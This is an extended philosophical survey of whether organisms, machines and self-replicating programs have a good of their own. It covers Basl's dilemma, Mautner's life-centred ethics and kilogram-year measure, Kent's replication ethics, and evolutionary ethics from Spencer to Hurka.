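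In 2010, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute synthesized a bacterial genome and put it into a cell of a related species, where it took control of the cell. That genome closely copied a natural one, so most of its genes still had an evolutionary history. A better test is Arto, an imaginary organism designed only to sustain itself and reproduce. The philosopher Sune Holm introduced Arto as a problem for Gary Varner, a biocentrist who held that nonsentient organisms have interests only because natural selection gave their parts functions. On Varner's view, Arto would have no interests even if it were identical to a natural bacterium that had them.

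In *Biological interests, normative functions, and synthetic biology*, Holm (2012) prefers the organisational theory, partly because it covers both designed and evolved organisms. Holm makes a similar case in *Organism and Artifact?* using "Paley organisms", living systems that are products of intelligent design.

Basl, in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*, replies that Arto shows only that *natural* selection isn't necessary. Arto's designers chose its membrane because it would act as a filter, and their choice is a kind of selection too. On this account, selection by designers gives Arto interests, but it also gives can openers interests.

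That still leaves organisms with no history of selection. Molecules might, for example, happen to come together as a perfect copy of *E. coli*. Basl accepts that such an "instant organism" would have no interests unless it had a mind. He compares it to gears thrown over his shoulder that happen to land in the arrangement of a clock. He says the result is not a clock, and that no purpose goes unfulfilled if nobody winds it.

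This is convincing about the clock, but less so about the bacterium. The instant bacterium would swim towards sugar and repair its membrane, and acid would destroy it as quickly as any other. If it divided, selection would begin to act on its descendants, and on Basl's theory they would acquire interests that it lacked, even if they behaved exactly as it did. Someone who finds this odd probably thinks that an organism's good depends on how it works now.

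### Basl's dilemma

In *The Death of the Ethic of Life* (2019), Basl builds the best defence of biocentrism he can, then argues that this defence makes biocentrism untenable. He counts a thing as having "welfare", roughly, if it has a good of its own.

A biocentrist needs a theory of welfare that doesn't require a mind. Dunnington explains that Basl sorts theories of welfare into three kinds. In the first, a being's welfare depends only on its conscious states. In the second, it depends on how those states relate to the world, as when someone gets what she wants. In the third, it can depend on facts that have nothing to do with the being's mind. A weed could have welfare only if a theory of the third kind is true.

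Basl then proposes that something is good for a weed when it promotes the weed's ends. He derives those ends from selection, since a weed has no desires to derive them from. By his definition, which Moosavi quotes, an organism has something as an end if and only if there was selection for it, at the level of individual organisms, in the population the organism descends from. Weeds exist because their ancestors survived and reproduced, so survival and reproduction are their ends, and weedkiller is bad for them. Basl thinks only selection can give ends to something without desires, because only selection gives a sense in which a part is *supposed* to do something and can fail at it.

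Basl argues that biocentrism needs an account of welfare based on selection, because without one nonsentient organisms have no welfare. But such an account implies that artefacts and some collectives have welfare too. The publisher's summary of Basl's book describes the artefacts as "everything from can openers to computers".

One way to exclude machines is to insist that only *natural* selection gives a thing ends. Dunnington thinks Basl is right to reject this, because it would imply that if God had designed plants for certain purposes, they would have no ends. Taylor instead replies that an organism's goals are its own, while a machine's are derived from ours. According to Moosavi, Basl and his co-author Ronald Sandler answered that "derived" could mean two things. It could mean that the thing exists for someone else's use, but farmers breed sheep for their own use, and breaking a sheep's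 legs is still bad for the sheep. Or it could mean that explaining the thing's ends requires mentioning someone else's intentions, but parents' intentions often help to explain what their children want in life, and those ends are still the children's own.

### Why Basl doesn't conclude that can openers matter

Basl could have concluded that people have duties to can openers. In a chapter called *The Moral Irrelevance of Biological Welfare*, he argues instead that the welfare of nonsentient things doesn't matter morally. His argument is roughly this:

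1. An oak and a can opener have the same kind of welfare.
2. There is no good reason to count this kind of welfare in organisms but not in artefacts.
3. The can opener's welfare gives nobody a moral reason.
4. So the oak's welfare gives nobody a moral reason either.

For the third claim, Basl adapts a thought experiment from environmental ethics in which the last man on Earth considers destroying all remaining nonsentient life before he dies. In his version, the last woman on Earth considers shutting down or destroying her remaining artefacts, and Basl thinks she clearly has no duty to spare them.

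Basl accepts step 2 of the five-step argument but rejects step 3 for anything that isn't sentient. Many sentientists deny that an oak has a good of its own. Basl agrees with biocentrists that it does, but thinks this good gives nobody a reason to act. If he is right, a self-maintaining machine without feelings could also have a good of its own that nobody needs to care about.

Moosavi objects that the thought experiment doesn't show whether the woman has no duty to her toaster because its interests don't matter or because it has no interests. If it has none, the first premise is false and nothing follows about the oak. In earlier work, Basl argued that people needn't worry about the interests of machines because they usually use machines as intended, and because psychological interests always come first. Moosavi finds this unconvincing, since people sometimes use machines for other purposes,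 and it isn't clear why the slightest human whim should outweigh any interest a machine has.

The original thought experiment is also a problem for Basl. Many people think the last man would do wrong to destroy the forests for no reason, but few of them think the same about the toaster. They can't keep both judgements if they accept that the oak and the toaster have the same kind of good and deserve the same treatment. Basl accepts that claim and gives up the judgement about the forests. Someone more confident in that judgement than in Basl's theory of welfare could reasonably keep it and reject the claim.

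Dunnington suggests two other replies for biocentrists. They could base moral standing on something other than welfare, but they would have to say what that is, and they could no longer argue from an organism's good to reasons for others, as the five-step argument does. Biocentrists who believe in God could say that only things God has selected for a purpose have welfare, but this would help only those who share that belief.

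### Moosavi's reply

Moosavi thinks Basl is wrong to try to derive an organism's good from purely causal facts. If something exists because of what its ancestors did, it doesn't follow that doing the same is good for it. Clay crystals may copy themselves with variations and so undergo natural selection, but people don't usually think crystals have ends. She makes the same complaint about the organisational theory. A heart's pumping keeps the heart in existence, but that doesn't make the pumping good unless it was already good for the animal, or for something else, to continue existing.

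Her alternative follows Bedau and the philosopher Peter McLaughlin, who argue that calling something a function already assumes that it benefits somebody. On this view, functions are evidence of a good rather than its source. One can then ask who benefits. A car makes noise, pollutes the air and carries people around, but only carrying people is its function, because that is what people want from it. If there had never been any people and a car had popped into existence, it could still roll, but it would have no function.

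A tree's roots would still have the function of taking up water if people had never existed. Moosavi argues that since this function doesn't depend on anyone outside the tree, the beneficiary must be the tree itself. The roots have no separate good, just as the animal, and not its eyes, benefits from seeing. Her example of a designed organism is the Merino sheep, whose long wool has a function that depends on human purposes but whose heart and legs have functions that serve the sheep. The same reasoning would give Arto a good of its own, since its membrane would serve Arto whatever its makers wanted.

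This account explains the difference between trees and can openers better than Varner's does, because it shows why the origin of a function seemed to matter. But it treats value as part of biology from the start, and many philosophers of biology reject that. They can say that a tree's roots are for taking up water because selection favoured roots that did so, without mentioning a beneficiary. Moosavi denies that her argument is circular, since philosophers can defend the value-based theory of function without first deciding whether plants have interests. But she admits that her argument depends on that theory being right and can't independently establish which things have interests.

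That limitation matters most for new kinds of machine. A robot might go on repairing itself for centuries after its makers have died. One engineer might say its repair arm still has a function and the robot is the beneficiary. Another might say the arm had a function only while people needed the robot. Moosavi's theory explains what they disagree about but doesn't settle who is right. Even if the first engineer is right, the robot may not matter morally, because Moosavi treats having a good of one's own as at most necessary for moral considerability.

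### Holm's organisational proposal

A biocentrist who wants a test they can apply to the robot may prefer Holm's approach, which bases interests on the capacity for self-maintenance. Holm claims that it gives organisms interests in a sense in which artefacts don't have them, and that it prevents conflicts between what a part is supposed to do and what is good for the organism. The female octopus shows why preventing such conflicts could be an advantage. After laying her eggs she stops eating, and she dies around the time they hatch. In 1977 the biologist Jerome Wodinsky removed a pair of glands from brooding females, which then began to eat again and lived longer. If selection favoured the glands' contribution to her death, the selected-effect theory implies that they are doing what they are supposed to do when they help to kill her. On the organisational theory, helping to kill her isn't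 one of their functions.

The main problem is that the proposal may also cover flames and hurricanes. According to Basl, Holm acknowledged this. Basl regards a naturally occurring hurricane as a paradigm of something without functions or purposes. In *Teleology and biocentrism*, Holm (2017) examines whether an organisational account can help biocentrists solve the problem of scope.

A biocentrist could exclude flames by requiring differentiation, but would need to explain why having several distinct parts gives a system a good. Mossio and colleagues require differentiation for parts to have *functions*. They say that closure alone gives a system norms, because the system must behave in a certain way or cease to exist. A candle flame has closure, so on their account it already has such norms. If an oak's good consists in meeting the conditions of its own existence, it is hard to see why a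 flame should need distinct parts before a draught can be bad for it.

Differentiation may not exclude enough either. Moosavi reports an objection from the philosopher Justin Garson about panic disorder. A panic attack makes a person anxious about having another, so she watches her body closely and misreads harmless sensations. She also avoids the place where the attack happened, so she never learns that it was safe. These mechanisms help maintain the disorder in different ways, and the disorder maintains them. So they seem to meet all three conditions, yet doctors regard them as dysfunctions, and nobody thinks therapy wrongs the disorder. A simpler example is autocatalysis, a chemical process in which the products of a reaction speed up that reaction. García-Valdecasas (2021) argues in *On the naturalisation of teleology* that autocatalysis has the defining features of autopoiesis without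 being alive.

### Accepting the wider scope

The remaining option, which is unpopular, is to accept that some machines have moral standing because they have a good of their own. *Consider the Xenobot*, a conference paper named after tiny moving machines that researchers build from frog cells, describes environmental ethicists as almost unanimous in denying that non-living artefacts have any moral standing.

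*A Framework for Grounding the Moral Status of Intelligent Machines* proposes a scale of moral status that makes this option easier to accept. Moral agents, which can act rightly or wrongly, have full status, and beings that can feel come next. A thing that has only a good of its own has a status between minimal and significant, so an unfeeling machine with such a good could matter a little, and a dog much more. Goodpaster similarly distinguishes whether a thing deserves moral consideration (considerability) from how much it deserves (significance).

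A low rank doesn't remove the difficulty, because on this scale anything with moral status can be wronged. If Basl is right that can openers have a good of their own, a man who throws away a working can opener because he has bought an electric one has wronged it slightly. Most people would say he doesn't need an excuse, even if he has an excellent one.

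## Self-replication as the purpose of life

Someone who thinks that an oak matters and a can opener doesn't could argue that living things, unlike can openers, make more of their kind and therefore have a good of their own. The chemist Michael Mautner gives the fullest account of this sort in *Life-Centered Ethics, and the Human Future in Space* (2009). He has grown algae and asparagus on nutrients from meteorites, and he hopes that people will send microbes to other solar systems.

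### From molecules to a duty

The argument has four steps:

1. Life is a process that results in complex molecular patterns reproducing themselves.
2. Organisms behave as if they were trying to survive and propagate.
3. Whatever an organism behaves as if it were trying to do is its effective purpose.
4. Humans are living things and share this purpose, so they ought to safeguard and propagate life.

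The patterns in step 1 are DNA sequences and the proteins they code for, which in turn help to copy the DNA. Step 3 relies on a principle that Mautner calls *observational equivalence*: two phenomena that are identical in everything observable are identical in fact. His examples are gravity and acceleration in relativity theory, and Turing's test of machine intelligence. He claims that if the behaviour of bacteria looks just like the pursuit of propagation, then propagation is their purpose in the only sense that observation can reveal. He doesn't suppose that bacteria plan anything.

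Animals don't always behave as if they were trying to propagate. A reed warbler will wear itself out feeding a cuckoo chick that has pushed the warbler's own eggs out of the nest. An animal that was deliberately trying to propagate would stop feeding the chick. Selection gave warblers a habit of feeding whatever gapes at them from the nest, and an observer can tell this habit from an aim because it persists when the chick is a cuckoo.

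Mautner could fall back on the selected-effect theory, which says that the purpose of a behaviour is whatever selection favoured it for. The warbler's purpose would then be propagation, and it would be failing at it. But selection favoured behaviour that propagated the warbler's own lineage. No organism behaves as if it were trying to propagate life in general. Some strains of *E. coli* release toxins that kill competing bacteria, and wolves kill coyotes, with which they share nearly all their genes. If humans share other organisms' purpose, it gives them a reason to raise children and perhaps to help their relatives, but no reason to send bacteria to another star.

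Mautner appeals to the unity of living things to get from one's own lineage to all life. Every cell uses the same cycle of genes and proteins, all life on Earth has a common ancestor, and yeasts share half of our genome. People also feel an affinity with other living things, which he thinks extends even to a cactus. These facts may explain why someone would care about life as a whole, but they don't show that propagating it is anybody's purpose.

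Applied to people, observational equivalence doesn't support step 4. Many people use contraception, and some take vows of celibacy. An observer who inferred people's purposes from their behaviour would conclude that propagation is one human aim among many, and that some people don't have it. In a short statement, *Seeding the Universe with Life*, Mautner (2005) writes instead that being part of life "defines our purpose". On this view, people have the purpose whatever they do. But belonging to something doesn't create a duty to extend it. A woman whose family has run the same bakery for two hundred years has no duty to have children who will keep it going.

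Mautner states the conclusion more strongly in some places than in others. Centauri Dreams' *Directed Panspermia* (2010) quotes him as saying that people have a "moral obligation" to plan for the propagation of life. In 2009 he called efforts that secure life, such as expansion into space, "morally imperative". In the same article he wrote more cautiously that the shared drive "can then define a human purpose", and he granted that all ethics are subjective. On the weaker reading, he is suggesting what people who already love life might do about it. That position is coherent, but it then relies on the love of life for its evaluative premise, and someone can love birds and children without loving microbes. Sivula (2022) points out in *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia* that even the case for seeding other planets depends partly on which theory of value is correct.

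Mautner also argues that species that seek to propagate life will survive and the others will perish. Even if this is true, the survivors need not be the best, as Moore's example of the cooling Earth showed.

### Kilograms multiplied by years

Mautner's ethics asks people to maximise life, which requires a way of measuring it. Mautner (2005), in *Life in the Cosmological Future*, adds up the mass of living matter over the time that it exists:

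BIOTA = ∫ B(t) dt

B(t) is the total living mass at time t, and the result is in kilogram-years. A one-kilogram plant that lives for a year contributes 1 kg-year, and a fifty-kilogram person who lives for a century contributes 5,000.

The estimate for the Solar System starts from about 10²² kg of carbon-rich asteroids. Of the elements living things need, nitrogen would run out first, limiting living matter to 0.06 kg per kilogram of asteroid, or 6 × 10²⁰ kg in total. If that mass lasted for the five billion years the Sun has left, the total would be 3 × 10³⁰ kg-years, about 750,000 times Mautner's upper estimate for all life on Earth so far.

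Mautner imagines using all 10⁴¹ kg of the galaxy's ordinary matter, partly as living matter and partly as its fuel. If each kilogram of living matter needs 100 watts, and fuel yields energy according to E = mc², living matter consumes about 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ of its own mass each year. A population of 3 × 10¹¹ kg would then use about ten tonnes a year and could continue for 10³⁷ years, by which time protons may decay, giving a total of 3 × 10⁴⁸ kg-years of life. Mautner presents such figures as limits set by physics and resources, not as predictions.

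| Scenario | Living matter | Duration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar System, no waste | 6 × 10²⁰ kg | 5 × 10⁹ years | 3 × 10³⁰ kg-years |
| Galaxy, matter used slowly | 3 × 10¹¹ kg | 10³⁷ years | 3 × 10⁴⁸ kg-years |
| Large population, soon gone | 6 × 10²⁰ kg | 5 × 10⁵ years | 3 × 10²⁶ kg-years |
| Population a ten-thousandth the size, long-lasting | 6 × 10¹⁶ kg | 5 × 10⁹ years | 3 × 10²⁶ kg-years |

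The last two rows have the same total in kilogram-years because one population is ten thousand times larger and the other lasts ten thousand times longer. The table assumes that each population stays constant until it ends. In Mautner's own example, one part in ten thousand of the living matter leaks away each year, so the large population starts shrinking at once, and the steady population with the same total is smaller by a factor of 500,000. The same leak would cut the Solar System's total to about 6 × 10²⁴ kg-years, not much more than Earth's total so far. Mautner says that it would seem preferable for life to exist as long as possible, rather than in a larger population for a shorter time. Many people would agree, but measuring value in kilogram-years doesn't support that preference.

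The measure also gives a kilogram of people the same value as a kilogram of bacteria. Twenty people who weigh fifty kilograms each contribute 1,000 kg-years in a year, and so does a tonne of *E. coli*. If nitrogen is scarce, bacteria score higher, because a kilogram of asteroid has enough nitrogen for 0.042 kg of bacteria but only 0.031 kg of mammals. If energy is scarce, people score higher, because their tissue uses about a hundredth as much power per kilogram. Neither fact seems relevant to whether people matter more than bacteria.

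In *Astroecology, cosmo-ecology, and the future of life*, Mautner (2014) acknowledges that the measure doesn't account for the quality of life. He adds that part of the biomass can support intelligent beings, and in 2009 he said that people may wish to maximise conscious life. But the measure gives the tank and the people the same score, so it can't be the source of that wish. In *How many lives does the future hold*, Newberry instead counts the future in "human-life-equivalents", and explicitly assumes that this unit will keep its moral meaning over cosmological timescales. Measuring life in kilograms avoids that assumption, but only because it treats all living matter alike.

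More strangely, the measure doesn't count replication at all. Mautner notes that a single bacterium living forever would give an infinite total. If the purpose of life is to propagate, a bacterium that never divided would have failed at it, yet this one would outscore a galaxy full of descendants that eventually died out. Kilogram-years measure how much living matter persists and for how long, so replication raises the total only by adding living matter.

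Mautner also holds that a danger to all life is an infinite risk, which no finite benefit could justify. But by his own figures, the universe could hold at most about 3 × 10⁵⁹ kg-years of life, so the loss would be enormous but finite.

### Salmon, worker bees, mules and tumours

Replication explains the sockeye salmon's life cycle better than self-persistence does. The salmon stops eating around the time it enters fresh water, swims upstream while its body breaks down, spawns and soon dies. This behavior helps it reproduce but not survive. Mautner attributes to organisms the purpose of both survival and propagation, but the salmon can't achieve both.

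It is less clear that replication explains what is good for the salmon. Suppose a biologist could give a female another healthy year after spawning, but no more eggs. On a strict replication account, the extra year would not benefit her. Anyone who thinks it would must be judging her good by something other than replication.

Most worker honeybees never have offspring. They raise their sisters, and a worker that stings a mammal usually dies. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton explained how natural selection can favour such sacrifice. The worker shares genes with the relatives she helps, so helping them breed spreads copies of her own genes. A replication theorist can therefore say that worker bees do replicate, indirectly. But this shifts the purpose from the bee to her genes, and makes the bee valuable as a means of copying them. On this view, a worker who can never find her way back to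 the hive has almost no value left, even though she is still alive.

Hamilton's explanation doesn't cover mules, which have no special role in helping horses or donkeys to breed. But the replication theorist can point to the mule's cells, which copy their DNA and divide throughout its life. Step 1 of the argument is about molecular patterns rather than offspring, so by its definition a mule is as alive as a horse.

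If dividing cells are enough, however, a tumour has more of what matters than the healthy tissue around it. Most cancers end their own replication by killing the body they live in, but one tumour of dogs spreads between animals during mating and has outlived the dog in which it began by thousands of years. By the standard of replicating cells, that dog is among the most successful that ever lived. Vets treat the disease with chemotherapy, and nobody thinks they should first weigh the tumour's interests against the patient's.

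The theorist can exclude the tumour by counting only the offspring of whole organisms, but this excludes the mule again. Counting dividing cells includes both. To include the mule but not the tumour, the theorist has to say that a mule's cells matter because of what they do for the mule. In that case the mule already has a good of its own that doesn't come from replication.

### Programs that copy themselves

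Computer programs had been reproducing and evolving for years by 2009, when Mautner wrote that organic life is the only known phenomenon that actively does both. In the early 1990s the biologist Thomas Ray released a handwritten self-copying program into a virtual computer called Tierra, where its descendants mutated and some became parasites on others. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) contrasts Ray's program with the work of John Koza, who found that a random search could produce self-copying programs that nobody had designed.

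Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, investigated how self-replicating programs might arise from random code. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, such as moving a pointer along the string or copying a byte. In each round the computer paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end and ran the result as one program for a limited number of steps. As it ran, the joined program could overwrite either or both of its halves. The computer then separated the halves and returned them to the soup, without rewarding any program for copying itself.

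In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. The researchers detected this partly by compressing the soup, since a soup full of copies compresses much better than random bytes do. They also ran the experiment under other conditions:

- When they stopped after 128 rounds, only 3 runs in 1,000 showed a takeover, so the replicators had rarely been there from the start.
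- When they planted one handwritten replicator, it took over within 128 rounds in 22 per cent of runs.
- When they turned off random mutation and fixed the pattern of pairings, about half of the long runs still showed a takeover.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that the replicators arose mostly because programs rewrote themselves and one another. A later study from the same team at Google, *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on this. Its test can detect a single self-copying program before it spreads. The soup had to produce about 5 million programs, on average, before one passed. Random sampling took 29 million programs when every byte value was equally likely, but only 450,000 when about half of the bytes were instructions. Random search can therefore find self-copiers faster than the soup does, given a suitable mix of bytes, although the programs need to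 interact for a self-copier to spread.

Whether replicators appear also depends on the programming language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried a language with a single instruction, in which the shortest replicator they could write was 60 bytes long, and a variant that allowed one of 25 bytes. No replicators appeared on their own in either language, even after billions of executions, although planted ones often took over.

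The 2024 study equates life in these soups with the rise and takeover of self-replicating programs. It does not claim that the programs matter morally, but anyone who grounds value in replication has to decide whether they do. If replication is enough to give something value, a takeover on a laptop is good, and switching the laptop off destroys about a hundred thousand valuable programs.

If molecules are valuable because they reproduce, it is hard to see why the programs should be excluded for not being made of molecules. Mautner restricts his ethics to organic life, partly because he doesn't want robots to replace it, but replication alone doesn't justify the restriction.

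Requiring complexity is more promising. In one version of the language Forth, a single byte can copy itself onto the neighbouring program, and few people would think this byte has a good of its own. By contrast, even the simplest cell has thousands of finely tuned molecules working together. A theorist who requires complexity must explain why it matters and whether a complex thing that didn't replicate, such as a mule, would matter just as much.

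The one-byte program also relies on the computer for nearly all of its copying. Perhaps a self-replicator must do most of the copying itself. That would rule out the program, but also viruses, which use their hosts' machinery, and the RNA in Spiegelman's test tubes, which needed an enzyme from the experimenters. The clearest remaining cases would be things like cells, which make the machinery that copies them. They are also the clearest cases of self-maintenance, so it would be difficult to tell whether their value came from replicating or from maintaining themselves.

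### Whether a second copy adds anything

Almost every program in the soup is different at the start of a run, but after a takeover most are copies or close variants of a few successful ones. Anyone who considers this an improvement must think that a copy adds value beyond that of the original.

In *Replication Ethics*, the physicist Adrian Kent asks whether this is true of conscious lives. He imagines that Alice, who is 21 and dying, has her brain scanned so that the rest of her life can run as a simulation on an isolated computer. With enough computing power for N lives, people could run Alice's life N times, identically, or the lives of N different patients once each. No simulated person would know about the others, and nobody outside would observe them. If each life has value V, both options are worth N × V. Since one scan probably costs less than N scans, copying Alice would be the sensible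 choice.

Kent is drawn to two principles that oppose this. *Replication inferiority* is the claim that N runs of Alice's life are worth less than N different lives. *Replication futility* is the claim that they are worth no more than one run. The usual reason for diminishing returns doesn't support either principle. An eleventh orange is worth less than the first because the eater has had enough, but no consumer is there to tire of Alice's repeated lives, and Alice remembers none of her other runs.

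A better reason is that if experience depends only on how a system processes information, identical runs on different computers might amount to one set of experiences. The runs are also hard to count, since one could regard a single computer as several by dividing each of its wires. Fairness also matters, because copying Alice gives her N lives and the other patients none. *Replication Ethics* also draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought that being replaced by two duplicates would be about as good as ordinary survival. He knew that the duplicates would live twice as many years between them, so he apparently gave the extra years little weight.

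If an exact copy of a life adds no value, a nearly exact copy can't add much. Changing the shade of one pixel of Alice's vision for a moment in her second run can't turn a worthless repetition into a second life of full value. Kent therefore suggests measuring the distance between lives and limiting the combined value of lives that are close together. He doesn't give a formula, but as a toy example, let the first life be worth 1 and let a second add its distance from the first, up to a maximum of 1. An exact copy then adds 0, a life at distance 0.1 adds 0.1, and a very different life adds 1.

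Kent warns against using a discount for similarity to rank groups of people, and suggests that a sensible measure would treat any two people now alive as infinitely far apart. He is less sure about two worker ants of the same species, or two amoebae. The discount could be severe for microbes. Mautner calculates that soluble nutrients in the asteroids could yield 10¹⁸ kg of microbes, or about 10³³ cells. If similar lives add little value, a varied collection of far fewer cells might be worth nearly as much, and perfect copying would add less value than any other kind of reproduction.

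However, replication futility implies that if a simulated life consists mostly of torture, running it a second time does no further harm, because an identical run adds nothing. This is much harder to believe than the claim about Alice.

The argument from information processing also concerns experiences, so it doesn't carry over to organisms that have none. Two potato plants grown from pieces of one tuber have the same genes, but blight can kill one and spare the other. Someone who thinks each plant has a good of its own will say that something bad has happened to the plant that died, but someone who values only the pattern the plants share has lost nothing, because the surviving plant still carries it.

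## Self-improvement and growth as the measure of value

Some philosophers think staying alive is worth little unless life also grows or surpasses what it was. A potato plant grown from a piece of tuber is usually no better than the plant it came from, so they would see little point in a line of such plants, however long it lasted and however far it spread. They disagree about what should grow, and each needs a way to tell growth from mere change.

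### Spencer's length and breadth

In 1879 Herbert Spencer proposed estimating how much life an animal has by multiplying the length of its life by its breadth, which is roughly how much the animal does in a given time. An oyster may outlive a cuttlefish, because its shell protects it and the water brings it food, but the cuttlefish does far more. To take invented numbers, an oyster that lives ten years with a breadth of 1 scores 10, while a cuttlefish that lives two years with a breadth of 8 scores 16.

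Spencer thought that conduct, meaning actions adjusted to ends, improves as life evolves. A single-celled animal swims about at random until it meets food or is eaten. A cod has to spawn a million eggs for two of its young to reach spawning age. An elephant smells food from far away, breaks off branches to eat, and defends itself with its tusks. Spencer thought that the most evolved conduct would preserve the individual, raise its young and help others to do the same, which would be possible only in a permanently peaceful society. He concluded that this is also the conduct people call good.

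The breadth of a life is hard to measure. Spencer ranked Victorian traders above the people he called savages, partly because a trader's business involves many complicated transactions. But a hunter who reads tracks and weather and knows the uses of hundreds of plants also does a great deal. Without a unit of breadth, Spencer could easily count the activities his own society admired and miss others.

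He also saw that his argument needed a further assumption. He said more life is good only if life brings more pleasure than pain. He thought even pessimists accept this test, since they condemn life for failing it.

### Moore's criticism

In *Naturalistic Ethics*, Moore objects that Spencer spends two chapters arguing that some conduct is more evolved than other conduct, then writes as if he had shown that it is better. Moore allows that more evolved conduct may be better, but says this is a separate claim, for which Spencer has given no argument.

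Moore then turns to the assumption about pleasure. Spencer seems to hold that more evolved conduct is better if it produces more life and life contains more pleasure than pain. But Spencer also says that pleasure is the ultimate aim, and Moore replies that, if so, these two conditions are not enough. The following example, with made-up numbers, shows why.

| | Amount of life | Pleasure per unit of life | Total pleasure |
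|---|---|---|---|
| A small amount of very pleasant life | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| A large amount of life barely worth living | 100 | 0.1 | 10 |

The second row has more life and still has more pleasure than pain, so it ranks higher by Spencer's conditions. Someone who values only pleasure has to prefer the first. If Spencer still prefers the second, he must think the quantity of life matters in itself, and he has given no argument for that.

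Moore was unsure how far Spencer was guilty of the naturalistic fallacy. He thought Spencer's main view was probably that pleasure is the only good and that evolution is the best guide to getting it. That view doesn't commit the fallacy, but it needs evidence that more evolved creatures get more pleasure, which would be hard to show even when comparing an elephant with a cod. If someone did show it, pleasure would still be the source of the value, and evolution would only be a sign of where to find it.

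### Why selection has no general direction

The biologist T. H. Huxley had used Moore's example of a cooling Earth ten years earlier, in his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*. He suggested that the survivors might be lichens, diatoms and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red. If the northern hemisphere grew hotter instead, he added, only tropical species might survive in the Thames valley. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants under present conditions, so when conditions change, it can reverse changes it produced earlier.

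Evolution can even return a population to an earlier state while the climate stays the same. Male side-blotched lizards in California have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males take territory from blue males. Yellow males sneak past orange males to mate with their females, but blue males guard their mates closely and keep yellow males out. When one type becomes common, the type that beats it begins to spread, so the most common colour changes every few years. Each change improves reproductive success at the time, but after three changes the population is back where it started.

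The most complex organisms alive today are far more complex than anything that lived three billion years ago. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that this doesn't require a general push towards complexity. Life began about as simple as it could be, so even random change would produce some organisms that were more complex. Tapeworms have since become simpler by losing their guts, and bacteria still flourish.

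Moore adds that calling this history progress is already an ethical judgement. He also points out that evolution from "lower" to "higher" happened only under certain conditions, and that the same natural laws would produce the reverse under others.

### Huxley's opposition and Dewey's reply

Huxley denied that selection leads to moral progress and thought that such progress depends on fighting it. He argued that those who push their competitors aside succeed in the struggle for existence, whereas morality requires people to restrain themselves and help others. Its aim is "the fitting of as many as possible to survive". He accepted that our moral feelings may well have evolved, but pointed out that a thief follows nature as much as a philanthropist does, because our immoral feelings evolved too.

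The American philosopher John Dewey replied in 1898, in an essay also called *Evolution and Ethics*, that Huxley's idea of fitness was too narrow. Humans live in societies, so fitness includes fitness for social life. Dewey imagines an early leader who refuses to let his group kill its sick and old. The leader says that caring for them will teach the group foresight and loyalty, which will help it in struggles with other groups. Huxley had also compared morality to a garden that a gardener protects from the surrounding wilderness. Dewey answers that the gardener uses some parts of nature to control others, so he isn't fighting nature as a whole.

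Dewey is right that kindness can help a group survive, and Huxley himself granted that the ethical process is, strictly speaking, part of the cosmic one. But Dewey also claims that whoever is fittest for the whole of present conditions, including society's habits and ideals, is the best. In a society built on slavery, a slave trader may fit those conditions better than someone who hides runaways. Dewey could say that fitness includes being ready for change, and that the trader will be unfit once slavery ends. But this makes the trader's wrongness depend on a forecast, when hiding runaways would be better even if slavery were going to last.

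### Nietzsche's will to power

In *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), Friedrich Nietzsche writes that a living thing seeks above all to discharge its strength, and that self-preservation is only a frequent side effect. "Life itself is will to power," he says. A salmon that swims upstream until its body fails fits this description well, but a dormouse that sleeps through the winter to save its strength fits it less easily.

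This claim describes what living things do, and Nietzsche gives a reason for not turning it into a rule. He mocks the Stoics for wanting to live "according to Nature". If they only mean living according to life, he asks, how could they do anything else? The same objection applies to power. If every living thing already seeks it, there is no point in telling anyone to seek it, and if some don't, they need a reason to start. Nietzsche still makes power the standard of value in *The Antichrist*, where he calls good whatever heightens the feeling of power.

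Nietzsche's idea of greater power is open to interpretation. The philosopher Bernard Reginster takes him to mean the overcoming of resistance. This at least gives a standard, since a climber who gets up a hard route has overcome more resistance than one who takes the path. But a torturer who breaks a stubborn prisoner has also overcome resistance, and Nietzsche might have accepted that the torturer has gained power in the same sense as the climber. Anyone who thinks that only the climber has achieved something good is judging their aims as well as the resistance they overcame.

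### Guyau and the expansion of life

The French philosopher Jean-Marie Guyau hoped to show that life's expansion leads to generosity. In *Outline of a Morality Without Obligation or Sanction* (1885), he identifies "the most intensive and extensive life possible" as the principle that governs both conscious and unconscious life. In his view, living things act because they have energy to spend, and pleasure usually follows from this activity without being its aim.

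He then argues that living means giving out as much as taking in. He compares life to fire, which lasts only by spreading. A full life therefore needs having children, teaching, and sharing one's joys and sorrows, and someone who lives only for himself has mutilated himself. A sense of duty is the pressure of life's energy once a person becomes aware of it. Even dying for someone else can expand life, because a person may live more intensely in that moment than in years of routine.

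Guyau's standard is how intense and wide-ranging a life is. Ansell-Pearson (2015), in *Beyond Obligation?*, reports that Guyau's superior being practises a variety of actions and combines the most delicate sensibility with the strongest will. This makes Guyau less of a pure biologist than he first appears, since an oak is alive but has no sensibility in the ordinary sense.

Guyau's account of duty has trouble with harmful talents. A gifted forger may feel a strong urge to use his skill, but that urge doesn't give him a duty to forge. Guyau could answer that cheating people cuts the forger off from the shared life that makes human pleasures worth having. That may be true of a lonely forger, but a conqueror may still share such a life with his army. Guyau also says that when lives conflict, a "more complete and larger life" has to regulate a smaller one. If "larger" means more energetic, the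 conqueror's life should regulate the lives of the villagers he attacks. If it means more generous, the standard is generosity, and a quiet person who visits a sick neighbour may meet it better than someone much more energetic. Moore thought Guyau was a clearer example than Spencer of someone trying to base ethics on evolution.

### Hurka's perfectionism

*Perfectionism* is the view that a good life consists in developing human nature. Versions of it go back to Aristotle, and the philosopher Thomas Hurka revived it in *Perfectionism* (1993). Hurka (2014) recalls in *Five Questions about Normative Ethics* that he wanted to rebuild the old theory with newer ideas, such as Saul Kripke's account of essential properties, which are roughly the properties a thing could not exist without.

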